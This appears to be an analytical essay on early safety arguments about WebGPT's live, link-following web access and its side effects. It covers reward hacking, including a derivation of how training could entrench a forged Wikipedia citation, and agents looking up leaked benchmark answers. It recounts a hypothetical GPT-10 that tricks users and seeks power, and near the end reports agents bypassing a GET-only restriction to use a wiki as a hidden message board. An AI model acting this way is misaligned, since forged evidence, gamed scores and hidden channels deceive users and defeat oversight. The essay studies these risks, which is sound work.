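# Early safety arguments about giving language models live internet access

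## What could WebGPT do on the live web?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage, and repeats that step to produce longer text. The information it learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and is limited to what the training data contained. In 2021 two research groups tried to overcome this limit by letting language models look things up on the internet. In July Facebook AI Research released a chatbot connected to a search engine. In December OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that ran searches, opened web pages and collected quotations from them before answering a question.

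Browsing the web means sending requests to other people's computers. Some requests only fetch a page, but others place orders, post comments or edit encyclopaedia articles, so a model that can send them could do harm by acting as well as by writing something false. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) discussed this possibility in three short paragraphs of *WebGPT*. They judged the risk from their own system "very low" and argued that developers should have to make a stronger case for safety as models improve. Later debate was about whether limits like WebGPT's are enough, and whether keeping language models offline would make anyone safer.

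A model has live web access if its searches or page requests reach real servers while it runs, rather than a stored copy of the web. Developers can grant this access at train time, while they are still adjusting the weights, at inference time, when people use the finished model, or at both. A browser fetches a page by sending a GET request, which by the web's standards should not ask the server to change anything. It typically submits a form by sending a POST request, which asks the server to do or store something. A side effect is a change in the world outside the model that the model's action causes and its task did not call for. For example, if a model asked to research crows leaves a comment on a birdwatcher's blog, the comment is a side effect.

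Boxing, an older idea from AI safety, means limiting an AI system's channels to the outside world so that it can do less harm. A computer with no network connection is a strict box. WebGPT's box had two openings, and most of the discussion below depends on how much the model could do through them.

### From a stored library to a web form

In *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, Facebook researchers Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021) built systems with the two lowest degrees of web access. The first used a stored document collection and needed no live access. They took about 109 million English pages from a November 2020 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and cut them into 250 million passages. A retrieval network turned the conversation into a list of numbers, software found the stored passages whose numbers were closest, and the dialogue model wrote its reply with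 those passages as extra input. The drawbacks the researchers listed were practical. A stored collection may be hard to keep current, may hold only so many documents, and doesn't use the ranking that search companies have refined over decades.

One step up is a search service that returns documents. In this setup, one network wrote a search query from the conversation, a search engine returned documents five at a time, and a second network used them to write the reply. The system could affect the outside world only through the short text of its query. The automatic tests were only partly live. Bing supplied a list of addresses, but the researchers looked up the text of those pages in their stored crawl, which made the comparison with the stored collection more direct. For the human evaluation, they switched to live Bing search. Crowdworkers who chatted with the searching model marked 46.5%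 of its replies as knowledgeable and 5.3% as factually incorrect, compared with 38.6% and 7.1% for a model without search.

Facebook put the method into a public chatbot the same month. According to Facebook AI Research's *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021), hallucinations (confident statements that are false) fell from 9.1% with the previous version to 3.0%. Kurt Shuster, a co-author of the dialogue paper, said in Engadget's *Facebook’s BlenderBot chat AI* that the chatbot generated a query, sent it to Bing and based its reply on the top few results.

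Facebook's researchers discussed only the dangers that the web posed to users. Komeili and colleagues worried that pages might be toxic, biased or wrong, and they expected the search engines' own filtering to help. Facebook AI Research acknowledged "new safety challenges" from internet search and long-term memory, and the remedies it described were for offensive replies. Neither discussed how a model's requests might affect anyone else, but there was little to discuss when the models sent out only search queries. Komeili and colleagues did call internet access a natural step towards systems that interact with the world, and they suggested goal-directed tasks as future work.

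WebGPT could search the web and follow links on live pages, but it could not submit forms. The model picked a link, received the text of the page behind it, and could pick another link from there. Its requests therefore went to whichever site a link pointed to, whereas Facebook's chatbot had only sent queries to a search service. Submitting forms would have opened up a large part of what a person does at a keyboard, including logging in, buying, posting and editing. "Read-only browsing" is a later shorthand for searching and following links without forms, logins or purchases. Researchers had already trained systems to operate browsers more generally before 2021. Nakano and colleagues cite work from 2017 and 2018 that used imitation and reinforcement learning to control web browsers for tasks other than answering questions.

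### One question about crows

Nakano and colleagues illustrate their browser with the question "How can I train the crows in my neighborhood to bring me gifts?" At the point they show, the model had already searched for ways to train crows to bring gifts, clicked on a post from the blog Outside My Window, quoted its claim that only crows and their relatives give presents to people, and returned to the search results.

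For its fifth action, the model received a page of plain text. The text began with the question, the quotation collected so far with its source's title and domain, and the model's past actions. It then gave the title of the current page, the scrollbar position, and the visible part of the search results, with numbered links. It ended with the number of actions left, 96 out of 100, and a prompt for the next action. The model had to reply with one of ten commands.

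| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search (query) | Sends the query to Bing and shows a page of results |
| Clicked on link (link number) | Follows that link to a new page |
| Find in page (text) | Jumps to the next place where the text occurs |
| Quote (text) | Saves the text as a reference, if it occurs on the current page |
| Scrolled down (1, 2 or 3) | Moves down the page that many times |
| Scrolled up (1, 2 or 3) | Moves up the page that many times |
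| Top | Returns to the top of the page |
| Back | Returns to the previous page |
| End: Answer | Stops browsing and starts the answer |
| End: Nonsense, or End: Controversial | Stops browsing and skips the answer |

Any other output counted as an invalid action, which used up one of the 100 actions and had no other effect. The list has no command for typing into a page, pressing a button or logging in. It also has no command for entering a web address, so the model could not visit an address it made up and could only follow search results and existing links.

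The software carried out each command, wrote a new summary and gave the model only that summary. The model therefore had no memory of earlier steps beyond what the summary recorded, which Nakano and colleagues call a fresh context. To pursue a scheme over several steps, the model would have had to leave traces of it in the written record or come up with it again each time. People could also inspect the whole browsing process afterwards. Nakano and colleagues list this among the advantages of their method because it let people check how an answer came about, but they do not present it as a way of catching misbehaviour.

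When WebGPT clicked a link, a script fetched the page's HTML, the code in which web pages are written, and a tool from Mozilla simplified it. Other programs converted the result to plain text, replaced each image with a written description, and extracted the text from PDF files. The model got an error message for other file types, errors and timeouts. Fetching a page this way normally involves a GET request, although the paper does not use the term.

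The software also filtered what it returned, to keep the model from cheating on its test. It removed all search results and links that led to Reddit or Quora, so that the model could not copy answers from those sites. It also blocked any page that shared a run of ten words with the question or with the reference answer, if there was one. Neither filter addressed the effects a request might have on the site that received it, and the technical appendix describes no filter that did. Nakano et al. credit two colleagues with computer security support but don't say what they did, so there may have been protections that the paper doesn't describe.

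Browsing ended when the model chose to answer, ran out of actions, or reached the maximum total length of quotations. If it had collected at least one quotation, it was then given the question and the quotations and wrote its final answer from them. The crow illustration stops before that point, but Nakano and colleagues print a finished answer to another question, picked at random from their test set, about why people treat certain words as bad. The model had gathered five quotations, three of them from a single Vermont Public Radio page, and wrote one paragraph that cited two of the five.

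### How OpenAI trained it

The original GPT-3 could not use this browser because it had not learned the format of the commands. OpenAI's researchers therefore fine-tuned it, continuing its training on a smaller set of examples chosen for the task. They did this for three sizes of the model, with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion weights.

Nakano and colleagues began by training the model to imitate human demonstrations, a method known as behaviour cloning. Contractors answered questions in a graphical version of the browser, and the model learned to issue the same commands. The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations, which took around 15 minutes each. Of the questions, 92% came from ELI5, a dataset built from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". With small exceptions, such as how far one command could scroll, the contractors had the same information and the same actions as the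 model. Neither could fill in forms, so the demonstrations included no examples of form-filling.

Imitation alone was unlikely to take the model far beyond the people it copied, so the team added a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons to score answers. Contractors saw two answers to the same question, each with its references, and judged which was better. There were about 21,500 such comparisons, of which the final reward models used around 16,000 for training. The reward model gives each answer a number, *r*, and training fits these numbers so that the gap between two of them predicts the human choice:

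P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win the comparison about 73% of the time. The contractors judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim. They did not have to research the facts independently, which would have been slow and subjective. A high score therefore depended heavily on how trustworthy the quoted pages looked to someone who read only the answer and its references.

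OpenAI's researchers then tried using the reward model in two ways. The first, reinforcement learning, adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model browsed and wrote an answer, the reward model scored that answer, and a penalty kept the model from drifting far from the version trained by imitation. To save effort, the researchers followed each full episode with 15 more in which the model only wrote an answer from the same references, so about one training episode in sixteen in this phase involved browsing. The second, best-of-*n* sampling, which Nakano and colleagues call rejection sampling, does not change the weights. The system produces *n* answers, the reward model ranks them, and the user sees the top one.

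People preferred the largest model's answers to those of the plain imitation model 68% of the time with best-of-64 sampling and 58% of the time with reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods brought little improvement over best-of-64 alone, so the researchers left reinforcement learning out of their main models. The best WebGPT was the 175-billion-weight model with imitation training and best-of-64 sampling. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people.

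Nakano and colleagues trained versions of WebGPT with reinforcement learning at all three model sizes. They state that WebGPT had live access "at both train and inference time", so these versions learned from their own browsing on the live web. They left reinforcement learning out of the main models because it added little to the scores, and they give no safety reason for doing so.

With up to 100 actions per attempt, best-of-64 could also issue as many as 6,400 commands for a single question. Nakano and colleagues suggest that the method worked partly because it could visit many more websites and judge the findings with hindsight. Best-of-64 does not train the model, but it still selects for whatever the reward model scores highly, and they warn that their reward model "can easily be overoptimized". Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score in a way its designers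 did not intend.

### Why OpenAI called the risk "very low"

Nakano and colleagues considered the danger that WebGPT might exploit the real-world side effects of its actions. Their example was a model with access to forms that edits Wikipedia to give its answer a reliable-looking source. WebGPT had no access to forms and could interact with the outside world only by sending queries to Bing and following existing links, so it could not directly edit Wikipedia.

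The word "directly" leaves a gap, which the authors address. They grant that a capable enough system could turn limited access into wider access, citing *Crystal Society*, a 2016 novel by Max Harms. But they write that WebGPT's capabilities "seem far below what would be required".

The rating therefore depended on a narrow interface and a weak model, and the interface could only be relied on while the model was too weak to get around it. The team judged the model to be that weak, but reports no experiment in which they gave WebGPT a chance to misuse a link or prompted it to try. The judgement is easy to accept because, in one of the paper's examples, WebGPT told the reader that the power of thought can make a wish come true. But gullibility about sources is poor evidence on whether a model could find and use a weakness in a website, and the paper offers no more direct evidence.

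OpenAI's blog post about WebGPT relied mainly on the model's weakness to argue that it was safe, while the paper relied mainly on the narrow interface and used the model's weakness only to rule out an escape from it. The environment "does not allow full web access", the company wrote in the post, but it does let the model send queries and follow existing links, "which can have side-effects". The interface therefore limits the danger without removing it. OpenAI judged from its experience with GPT-3 that the model was nowhere near capable enough to exploit these effects dangerously. The two versions are compatible, since Nakano and colleagues also mention side effects of WebGPT's actions and never claim that there are none. The blog post is more candid, though it gives no example of a link that changes something when a browser follows it.

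OpenAI also said that the model's access to the web brought "new risks at train time". It added that these risks grow with capability and that it was working on internal safeguards, which it did not describe. Nakano and colleagues wanted the burden of proof to rise with capability, and suggested tripwire tests, which plant opportunities to misbehave to expose exploitative behaviour early. The Decoder's *OpenAI*, a news report on WebGPT, changed the warning to one about giving better models *full* internet access, whereas OpenAI was writing about the limited access that WebGPT already had.

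When Nakano and colleagues explain the design of their browser, every reason they give concerns the task. Bing was already a powerful search engine with an up-to-date index, and using it let them concentrate on the higher-level skill of answering questions with a search engine, which people do well and a language model can copy. Answering a Reddit user's question does not require a login. They present the browser's limits as a safety argument only later, in the discussion of risks, to explain why the danger is small. Neither the paper nor the blog post contains the term "read-only" or a statement that forms were withheld to protect the web.

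The restriction most likely came with the task, and the authors then correctly counted it as a protection. They may have intended it as both from the start, since OpenAI's phrase about not allowing full web access sounds like a deliberate boundary and the project had security staff. But the task is the only motive on record. A product that books flights or orders groceries needs forms, and the case for leaving them out would have to rest on the risk argument alone, because none of WebGPT's stated design reasons would count against adding them.

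## How could training teach a model to exploit the web?

In the Wikipedia example, a model with access to web forms forges its own source. Nakano and colleagues thought reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behaviour if the model ever discovered it by chance, even if no human demonstrator had done it. They did not test this prediction, which concerns a system with more access than WebGPT had.

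The prediction requires only that some action raises the score and that the scoring method cannot detect how the model raised it, so the model does not have to want to deceive anyone.

### From a lucky edit to a habit

Suppose that a version of WebGPT that can submit web forms needs a source for a claim about crows and cannot find one. During reinforcement learning, a model picks its actions partly at random, so it sometimes does things that its demonstrators never did. In one attempt out of many thousands, it opens the editing page of a Wikipedia article, types a sentence that supports the claim, saves the change, returns to the article and quotes the sentence. The browser software accepts any quotation whose text occurs on the current page, so it accepts this one and stores it with the article's title and Wikipedia's domain name.

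Suppose a model forges a sentence in Wikipedia and cites it five minutes later to support a claim. At the end of the attempt, the reward model receives the question, the answer and the references, but not the list of commands, so it could not detect that the sentence was new. The contractors whose comparisons trained the reward model worked from the same material, and Nakano and colleagues encouraged them to give most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information. The forged sentence would make the claim look supported.

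The score goes up, and training makes the commands that led to it, including the edit, slightly more likely. The team did not discount rewards over time, so the final score counts in full however early the edit came. The 15 answer-only repeats that follow each attempt would reuse the forged quotation, giving the model practice in writing answers around it. The next time the model lacks a source, it is a little more likely to try an edit, and each success makes another more likely. *Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI* describes the same loop for an imaginary model called Alex. If Alex tried an illegitimate way of raising its reward even once while exploring, the action would be "self-reinforcing".

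Anyone who read the record of commands would see the edit. But the reward model scores thousands of these attempts automatically, so someone would notice it only by deliberately checking the records.

A milder version of the problem can arise even if the model never submits a form. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure encourages models to pick references that labellers will find convincing, even when those references do not fairly reflect the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed. They suggest debate as one remedy, in which developers train models to find evidence both for and against a claim. Debate should help against one-sided selection, but it would do less against forged evidence unless the opposing model could also look up who had edited the page.

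### How much reward does an exploit need?

The penalty for drifting away from the imitation model works against this loop. In simplified form, training maximises

average reward-model score − β × KL(new model ‖ imitation model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the two models behave. It is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable a course of action has become, averaged over what the new model does. It is measured in nats, and β is the number of reward points subtracted per nat. The team applied the penalty token by token, and on average these penalties add up to the same quantity over an attempt.

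How much extra reward does a rare exploit need before it takes over? The derivation below is not in the WebGPT paper, and its numbers are illustrative. Divide all attempts into those that use the exploit and those that do not. The imitation model uses it with probability p, and attempts that use it score Δ points more than the rest. If training raises the probability to q, the objective changes by

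qΔ − β × [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The first term is the reward gained and the second is the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives the best value of q:

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × e^(Δ/β)

Training to the optimum therefore multiplies the odds of the exploit by e^(Δ/β). The exploit appears in more than half of all attempts once

Δ > β ln((1 − p)/p), which for small p is roughly β ln(1/p)

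Turning a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 attempts into a certainty makes it 10,000 times as probable. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2, so the penalty for the change is about 9.2β points, and training favours the change if the exploit adds more than that to the reward.

Suppose p is 1 in 10,000 and Δ is one point, which means winning 73% of comparisons on the paper's scale. With β at 0.2, the threshold is 1.84 points. The exploit falls short of that, but its frequency still rises from 0.01% to about 1.5%. Lowering β to 0.02 reduces the threshold to 0.18 points, and the exploit then appears in almost every attempt.

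Nakano and colleagues list a coefficient of 0.02 among WebGPT's training settings. With a penalty that small, a one-in-10,000 exploit would have to win only about 55% of comparisons to be worth adopting. People preferred the answers of the largest model trained with reinforcement learning over those of the plain imitation model 58% of the time, which corresponds to about 0.32 points. An exploit worth one point would have added three times as much as everything that model learned from the reward.

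Rarity offers little protection, because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of 1/p.

| Initial frequency of the exploit | Extra reward needed at β = 0.02 | Extra reward needed at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.18 points | 1.84 points |
| 1 in a million | 0.28 points | 2.76 points |
| 1 in a billion | 0.41 points | 4.14 points |

The team also limited divergence by stopping training early, which they say partly replaced careful tuning of the penalty coefficient. The largest model stopped at a divergence of about 12 nats per attempt, the smallest at 10.5 and the middle one at 6.8. Making a one-in-10,000 exploit nearly certain takes 9.2 nats, so the largest and smallest models had room for it. Even 6.8 nats would have allowed the exploit in about 79% of attempts. These are upper limits, since ordinary learning also adds to the divergence and probably accounted for most of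 it. The penalty was there to keep the model from overoptimising the reward model, and the team never presented it as protection for other people's websites.

### Would training have found it?

The formula describes where training would lead if it ran long enough to find the best trade-off. But training can only strengthen an action the model has taken at least once, and this was probably a much bigger obstacle to WebGPT learning to exploit the web than the penalty was.

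The settings that Nakano and colleagues list allow a rough estimate of how likely training was to come across an exploit. The largest model went through 18 rounds of reinforcement learning, each running 256 copies of the browser in parallel for 256 steps, for a total of about 1.18 million steps. A step is one command or a piece of a longer text. If we guess that a browsing attempt and its 16 answers together took around 100 steps, the run contained about 12,000 browsing attempts. An exploit that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would then have come up about once, and one that occurs once in a million would most likely never have come up.

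Finding the edit once might not have been enough either. The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, limits how much each update changes the model, so the model would have had to find the edit again before it became a habit. If the model first found it in the seventeenth round, the finished model might have been barely more likely to try it than before.

Both obstacles shrink as models improve and training runs get longer. Editing Wikipedia takes several unusual commands in a row. If the model had a one-in-ten chance of choosing correctly at each of four steps, it would complete the edit once in 10,000 tries on average. A model that understands what an edit button is for can put the steps together on purpose instead of by luck. *Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI* treats Alex as a model of this kind, so its motives determine whether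 it takes an opportunity to cheat. It also concedes that good security could make such opportunities rare, and that Alex might consistently find it easier to raise its reward in more normal ways.

This helps explain the phrase "even at train time" in *WebGPT*'s warning. The largest model was weak, its training was short, and the exploit was out of reach. None of these conditions would hold for a stronger successor that could fill in web forms. Failed attempts also matter on the live web. Researchers can reset a simulation after each attempt, but a clumsy Wikipedia edit stays up until someone reverts it, even if it earned no reward.

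### Imitation and best-of-64

The danger depends on how developers use the scores. Training by imitation makes the demonstrators' commands more likely and ignores the answers' scores. The model might occasionally try an exploit that nobody demonstrated, but success would not make it more likely to try again. Imitation does, however, copy whatever shortcuts people take. Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI asked their contractors in a survey whether they had come up with any shortcuts to do the task more quickly, but do not report the answers.

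The reward model had a small influence even on the imitation models, because the team used its scores to choose how many times to train each one on the full set of demonstrations (two to five, depending on the model's size). Choosing among so few options is very unlikely to pick out a one-in-10,000 behaviour.

Best-of-64 sampling, the method behind the best WebGPT model, falls in between. If one attempt in 10,000 contains the exploit, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts does is 1 − 0.9999^64, or about 0.6%. If the forged reference always won the ranking, users would see it in about one question out of 157. Sampling doesn't update the model, so the next question carries the same risk. Best-of-64 can make users meet a given behaviour at most 64 times as often as a single attempt would, while reinforcement learning has no such limit.

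Best-of-64 is worse for the websites involved than that comparison suggests, because the system discards 63 of its answers but cannot undo the actions that led to them. If the model can submit forms, any of the up to 6,400 actions behind a single answer could change a real site. A model that forged an edit in one of every 10,000 attempts would make about 64 forged edits over 10,000 questions, compared with about one if it attempted each question only once.

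Nakano and colleagues also suspect that their reward model was more robust to best-of-*n* than to reinforcement learning because most of the answers it was trained on came from imitation and best-of-*n* models. Their comparisons could not have taught it to penalize forged edits under either method, since none of the models that produced those answers could make such edits.

### From Wikipedia to GPT-10

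Jacob Hilton, who co-led the WebGPT project, extended the Wikipedia example in an interview for Chris Patrick's *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, an article for lay readers. In his version, the developers of a far more capable successor, "GPT-10", have accidentally trained it to trick people. GPT-10 edits Wikipedia and shows the user the edited page as its citation. If the user notices and blocks the edits, it hacks into Wikipedia's servers and changes the pages there. Hilton worried that, in the long run, the best way for it to keep tricking people would be to acquire power. In an example he called contrived, it locks the user in prison to make sure it still gets its reward.

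Only the first of these steps follows from the mechanism above. A model that chooses among commands partly at random could plausibly come across an edit button, but it is very unlikely to break into a server that way, and it would have no opportunity to practise imprisoning people. The later steps also assume that training has taught the model to pursue approval in general and that the model can plan new ways to get it. The same rewards could instead teach a narrow habit, such as editing an article whenever a source is missing. A model with that habit would be a nuisance to Wikipedia's editors, but blocking its edits would stop it. WebGPT provides no evidence about which lesson a more capable model would learn. Hilton's story is right that, in either case, if developers block one exploit but leave the scoring unchanged, training will reward the next one the model finds.

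Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Nakano and colleagues thank for suggesting the project, pointed out, however, that WebGPT was not learning from the long-run consequences of its actions on the internet, because its reward came from human evaluations of its answers or its browsing. In the published method, the reward model scored only the answer and its references.

This limits which side effects training could strengthen. If a company rewarded a model for the number of visitors to a website, anything that brought in visitors would count, including spam and effects that nobody could trace. A stray comment on a birdwatcher's blog would not have affected WebGPT's reward, because a change to the web could raise the score only if the model quoted it or it improved the answer in some other way before the attempt ended. Christiano's point therefore applies to most side effects, which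 are less likely to become habits, but not to the Wikipedia edit, which would raise the score within a few commands by misleading whoever judges the answer.

### Looking up the answers

All of these exploits change something on the web. A model can also exploit information that is already there, for example by finding the published answer to a test question instead of working it out. This does not harm the site that hosts the answer, and a model can do it easily even if it can only search and follow links. But the test no longer measures what its designers intended, and training is also harmed if the same questions supply the reward.

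WebGPT's filters guarded against this by blocking Reddit, Quora and pages that repeated the question. When Nakano and colleagues tested the model on TriviaQA, a set of short questions taken from trivia websites, they also blocked trivia websites.

Later developers have tested search agents on public benchmarks whose questions and answers are on the web. In 2025 Han and colleagues named the resulting problem search-time contamination and detected it by checking whether an agent's searches returned pages from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for it across the wider web. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose every search and page visit they could inspect, on six medical benchmarks and looked for three kinds of leak: search results that pointed to a benchmark or exam site, pages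 that contained the wording of the question, and pages that contained both the wording and the answer. They used another language model to identify the last kind. A manual check on one benchmark showed that it had found 83% of the true cases, with no false positives.

The totals and shares below come from adding up their counts.

| Benchmark | Questions | Questions where the agent retrieved the answer | Share |
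|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 | 24% |
| MMLU, medical subsets | 544 | 42 | 8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 | 3% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 | 3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 3 | 2% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 | 1% |

When the agent retrieved an answer, it usually adopted it. In one case, it found the answer on Chegg, a study-help site, and dropped its own line of reasoning in favor of what the page said. On MedMCQA, the agent answered 87% of all questions correctly, but 98% in the largest group of questions with a leaked answer. On the harder MedXpertQA, the corresponding figures were 41% and 73%. Agents also differ greatly in how often they visit pages with both the question and the answer. Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial system, did so for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions, while Tongyi's rate on that benchmark was 3%.

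Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. This figure is less solid than the counts. On that subset, the agent correctly answered 24.8% of all questions (37 of 149) and 20.8% of those for which its searches had turned up no benchmark or exam site (16 of 77). Comparing these percentages assumes that the two groups of questions are equally hard. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did better on the questions without such search results. A benchmark site in the results also doesn't prove that the agent was looking for one, because a search engine can return it for an ordinary medical query.

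Developers see the same problem in their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports scores on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that require a model to search the web. A month after publication, Anthropic corrected the scores because an improved "cheating detection pipeline" had found unintended solutions that earlier checks missed. The pipeline flagged 11 in the version where one agent delegated research to several others. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the single-agent version, Anthropic found three more unintended solutions and marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

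The effect on the scores was tiny, and the eight answers that survived suggest the model often took a shortcut it did not need. The corrections mainly show how hard such cases are to catch. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked a list of websites, had a second model review every transcript, and had people check whatever it flagged. A later pass still found three more cases.

Both sets of measurements were taken on finished models, so they do not establish that training strengthened the habit. But if developers used public questions like these for reinforcement learning, the argument about rare exploits would apply with a much higher starting frequency, because the agent already comes across the answer in about a quarter of its attempts. With p at 0.24 and WebGPT's coefficient of 0.02, looking up the answer would become the main strategy if it scored about 0.02 points more than working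 it out. The penalty would do little to prevent this, so developers would have to remove the pages, as OpenAI did with Reddit and Quora, or use questions whose answers are not online.

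## Does allowing a model only to read prevent side effects?

Allowing a model only to read prevents most side effects, but not all. OpenAI conceded that following an existing link can have side effects. For example, a link can delete a file if the website's builder set it up that way. Even a link that changes nothing makes the server do some work and reveals something about the visitor to the server's owner. Which of these effects WebGPT could have caused depended on details that "read-only" doesn't specify, such as whether the model was logged in anywhere.

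### What the HTTP standard means by "safe"

HTTP is the set of rules that browsers and web servers use to exchange messages. Every request begins with a method, a word such as GET or POST that indicates what the sender wants. The current rules for methods are in RFC 9110, a standard from June 2022. IPFYI's *RFC 9110* explains that it replaced a series of earlier documents going back to RFC 2616. Under both RFC 9110 and the version in force when OpenAI built WebGPT, a method is safe if its meaning is essentially read-only, so that the sender neither requests nor expects any change on the server. Reasonable use of a safe method should also cause no harm, loss of property or unusual burden. The standard classifies GET as safe, but not POST.

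The definition covers what the sender asks for, but the server's response depends on the program its owner installed. That program can respond to a GET request by deleting a record, and nothing in the network checks for this. Even well-built servers change a little, because they may log requests or keep statistics, according to MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers.

RFC 2616 acknowledges that nobody can guarantee a GET request will have no side effects, and that some sites treat such effects as a feature. It says the user is not accountable for them because "the user did not request the side-effects". This is a sensible way to divide blame between a visitor and a website, but it does little to contain an AI system. A file deleted because a model followed a link is lost regardless of who was at fault.

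The method can also make a harmless request look unsafe. A table in the IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the organization that develops internet standards, marks POST as only "potentially" unsafe because some sites use it for ordinary searches. Blocking POST therefore blocks some harmless reading. The draft proposes a new method, QUERY, that would send the search text in the body of the message and still count as safe.

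When OpenAI announced WebGPT in December 2021, a reader asked in an online forum whether the company had let GPT-3 out of its box. One commenter took OpenAI's description to mean that the model could send only GET requests and closely related ones. The commenter said that under the HTTP standard these requests should do nothing worse than waste bandwidth, but that on many websites they do all sorts of things. The commenter added that browsers had become more cautious about fetching links in advance partly because too many users had logged themselves out, deleted files or banned people that way.

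### The accelerator that clicked "delete"

The best-documented case of this kind is Google Web Accelerator, a program released in May 2005 that was meant to make browsing feel faster by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked on them. *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on Signal v. Noise, the blog of the software company 37signals, describes how customers of Backpack, the company's online organiser, reported that their pages were disappearing. The company concluded that Google's program was in effect clicking every link it found, including those labelled "delete this".

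Backpack's delete links had an "Are you sure?" prompt, but it didn't stop the accelerator from triggering them. The prompt was a small script that ran in the browser when a person clicked the link. The accelerator requested the link's address directly, so the script never ran. WebGPT's text-based browser would probably have skipped such a prompt too.

Other users reported similar trouble on the same day. One said the program had deleted important sales leads from his company's database, and another said it kept signing him out of his webmail by fetching the sign-out link. Gruber (2005), a technology blogger, added that the program would distort site statistics by requesting pages nobody read.

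Contemporary accounts differ on when the accelerator fetched a link. One commenter on Signal v. Noise tried it on pages with delete links and lost nothing. Another could get it to fetch only links that a page had marked for prefetching, and a third found that it fetched a link after the mouse had rested on it for about half a second. A fourth suspected that Google was showing some users stored copies of other people's pages, and that those users clicked "delete" themselves. The deletions are well attested, but prefetching may not explain all of them.

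Programmers argued about who was to blame. In *Google's Accelerator in need of a recall*, David Heinemeier Hansson wanted Google to withdraw the program at once. Many of those who replied sided with Google because the damaged sites, unlike its software, did not follow the standard. In *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, Willison (2005) at first defended the sites. RFC 2616 advises that GET requests "SHOULD NOT" do anything but retrieve, a phrase that in internet standards allows exceptions for good reasons. He thought putting delete links behind a login was a good enough reason. He changed his mind in the same post, because a malicious page can make a logged-in user's browser send the same requests.

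The lesson Heinemeier Hansson drew in the comments on Signal v. Noise applies to AI developers. Web developers had assumed that only people would click on things behind a login, and had been careless there. A program that acts inside a person's session breaks that assumption, even if it follows every rule.

Google restricted what the program fetched. *Google Web Accelerator* (Deaton, 2005), a message sent to WordPress developers that October, quoted the company as saying that the program fetched only links that should have no side effects. In practice, it skipped encrypted pages and any address containing a question mark, which usually introduces variables such as the number of the record to delete. This rule relied on a guess about how people build websites, and the program could still have fetched a delete link without a question mark. Bicking, a programmer commenting on the newer version,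 thought the change might be enough but wasn't sure. He also noted that unsafe links were as old as the web and that nobody was going to repair all the old, unmaintained applications that contained them.

### What changes without a login

WebGPT had no way to log in. This protected other people's data more than the restriction to following links did, because most destructive links work only for someone with an account. A site will normally hide a delete link from visitors who aren't logged in, and will reject the request if they find the address anyway. WebGPT could not have deleted a Backpack page, signed anyone out of their email or banned a forum member.

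Even without a login, a model that only reads pages can trigger actions that a site lets anonymous visitors perform by following a link. Instiki, an early wiki program, had a "Revert" link that restored an older version of a page through a GET request. According to one of the replies to Heinemeier Hansson, search engines' crawlers, the programs that visit pages to index them, had been damaging the wiki on Instiki's own site by following its links. A login is also unnecessary when the address itself grants permission. For example, if someone pastes a personal unsubscribe link into a public discussion, anyone who follows it may cancel that person's subscription.

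With the revert link, a model could carry out a version of the Wikipedia forgery without filling in a form. If an older version of a wiki page contained a sentence that supported the model's claim, the model could follow the link to restore the sentence and then quote it. It could not write a sentence of its own, and few questions from Reddit would lead it to the revision history of an obscure wiki. But Nakano and colleagues argued that editing was not "directly available" to the model, which is true of Wikipedia but not of a site like Instiki's.

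Their other argument, that WebGPT was too weak to misuse its access, addresses deliberate exploitation but not accidents, which require no ability. Google's accelerator had no goals and no understanding of the links it fetched. A weak model might even cause more accidents than a strong one, because it is less likely to realise what a link does.

Accidents were rare because crawlers constantly follow links on public pages, so a link that lets any visitor destroy something tends to cause trouble early and get fixed. 37signals made the same point in its warning, which described public pages as hard to damage. WebGPT also followed far fewer links than a crawler, and it had learned from people to choose ones that looked relevant to a question. OpenAI's rating of the risk as "very low" was therefore probably right for accidents too, although the company did not give these reasons.

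The same restriction failed with stronger models. OpenAI later allowed some of its agents to send only GET requests, and The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* reports that they got around this with 25-year-old wiki software that accepts edits through GET. Fortune (2026), citing a group of independent researchers, the Nightingale collective, reported that the agents used the wiki, a mostly dormant German programming site, as a private message board for about two months. OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September 2026, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026).

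These agents found the kind of site that the December 2021 reply had warned about. But they could also write web addresses, which WebGPT had no command for. A sender needs this ability to post a new message through a GET request, because the text has to go in the address.

### Load and traces

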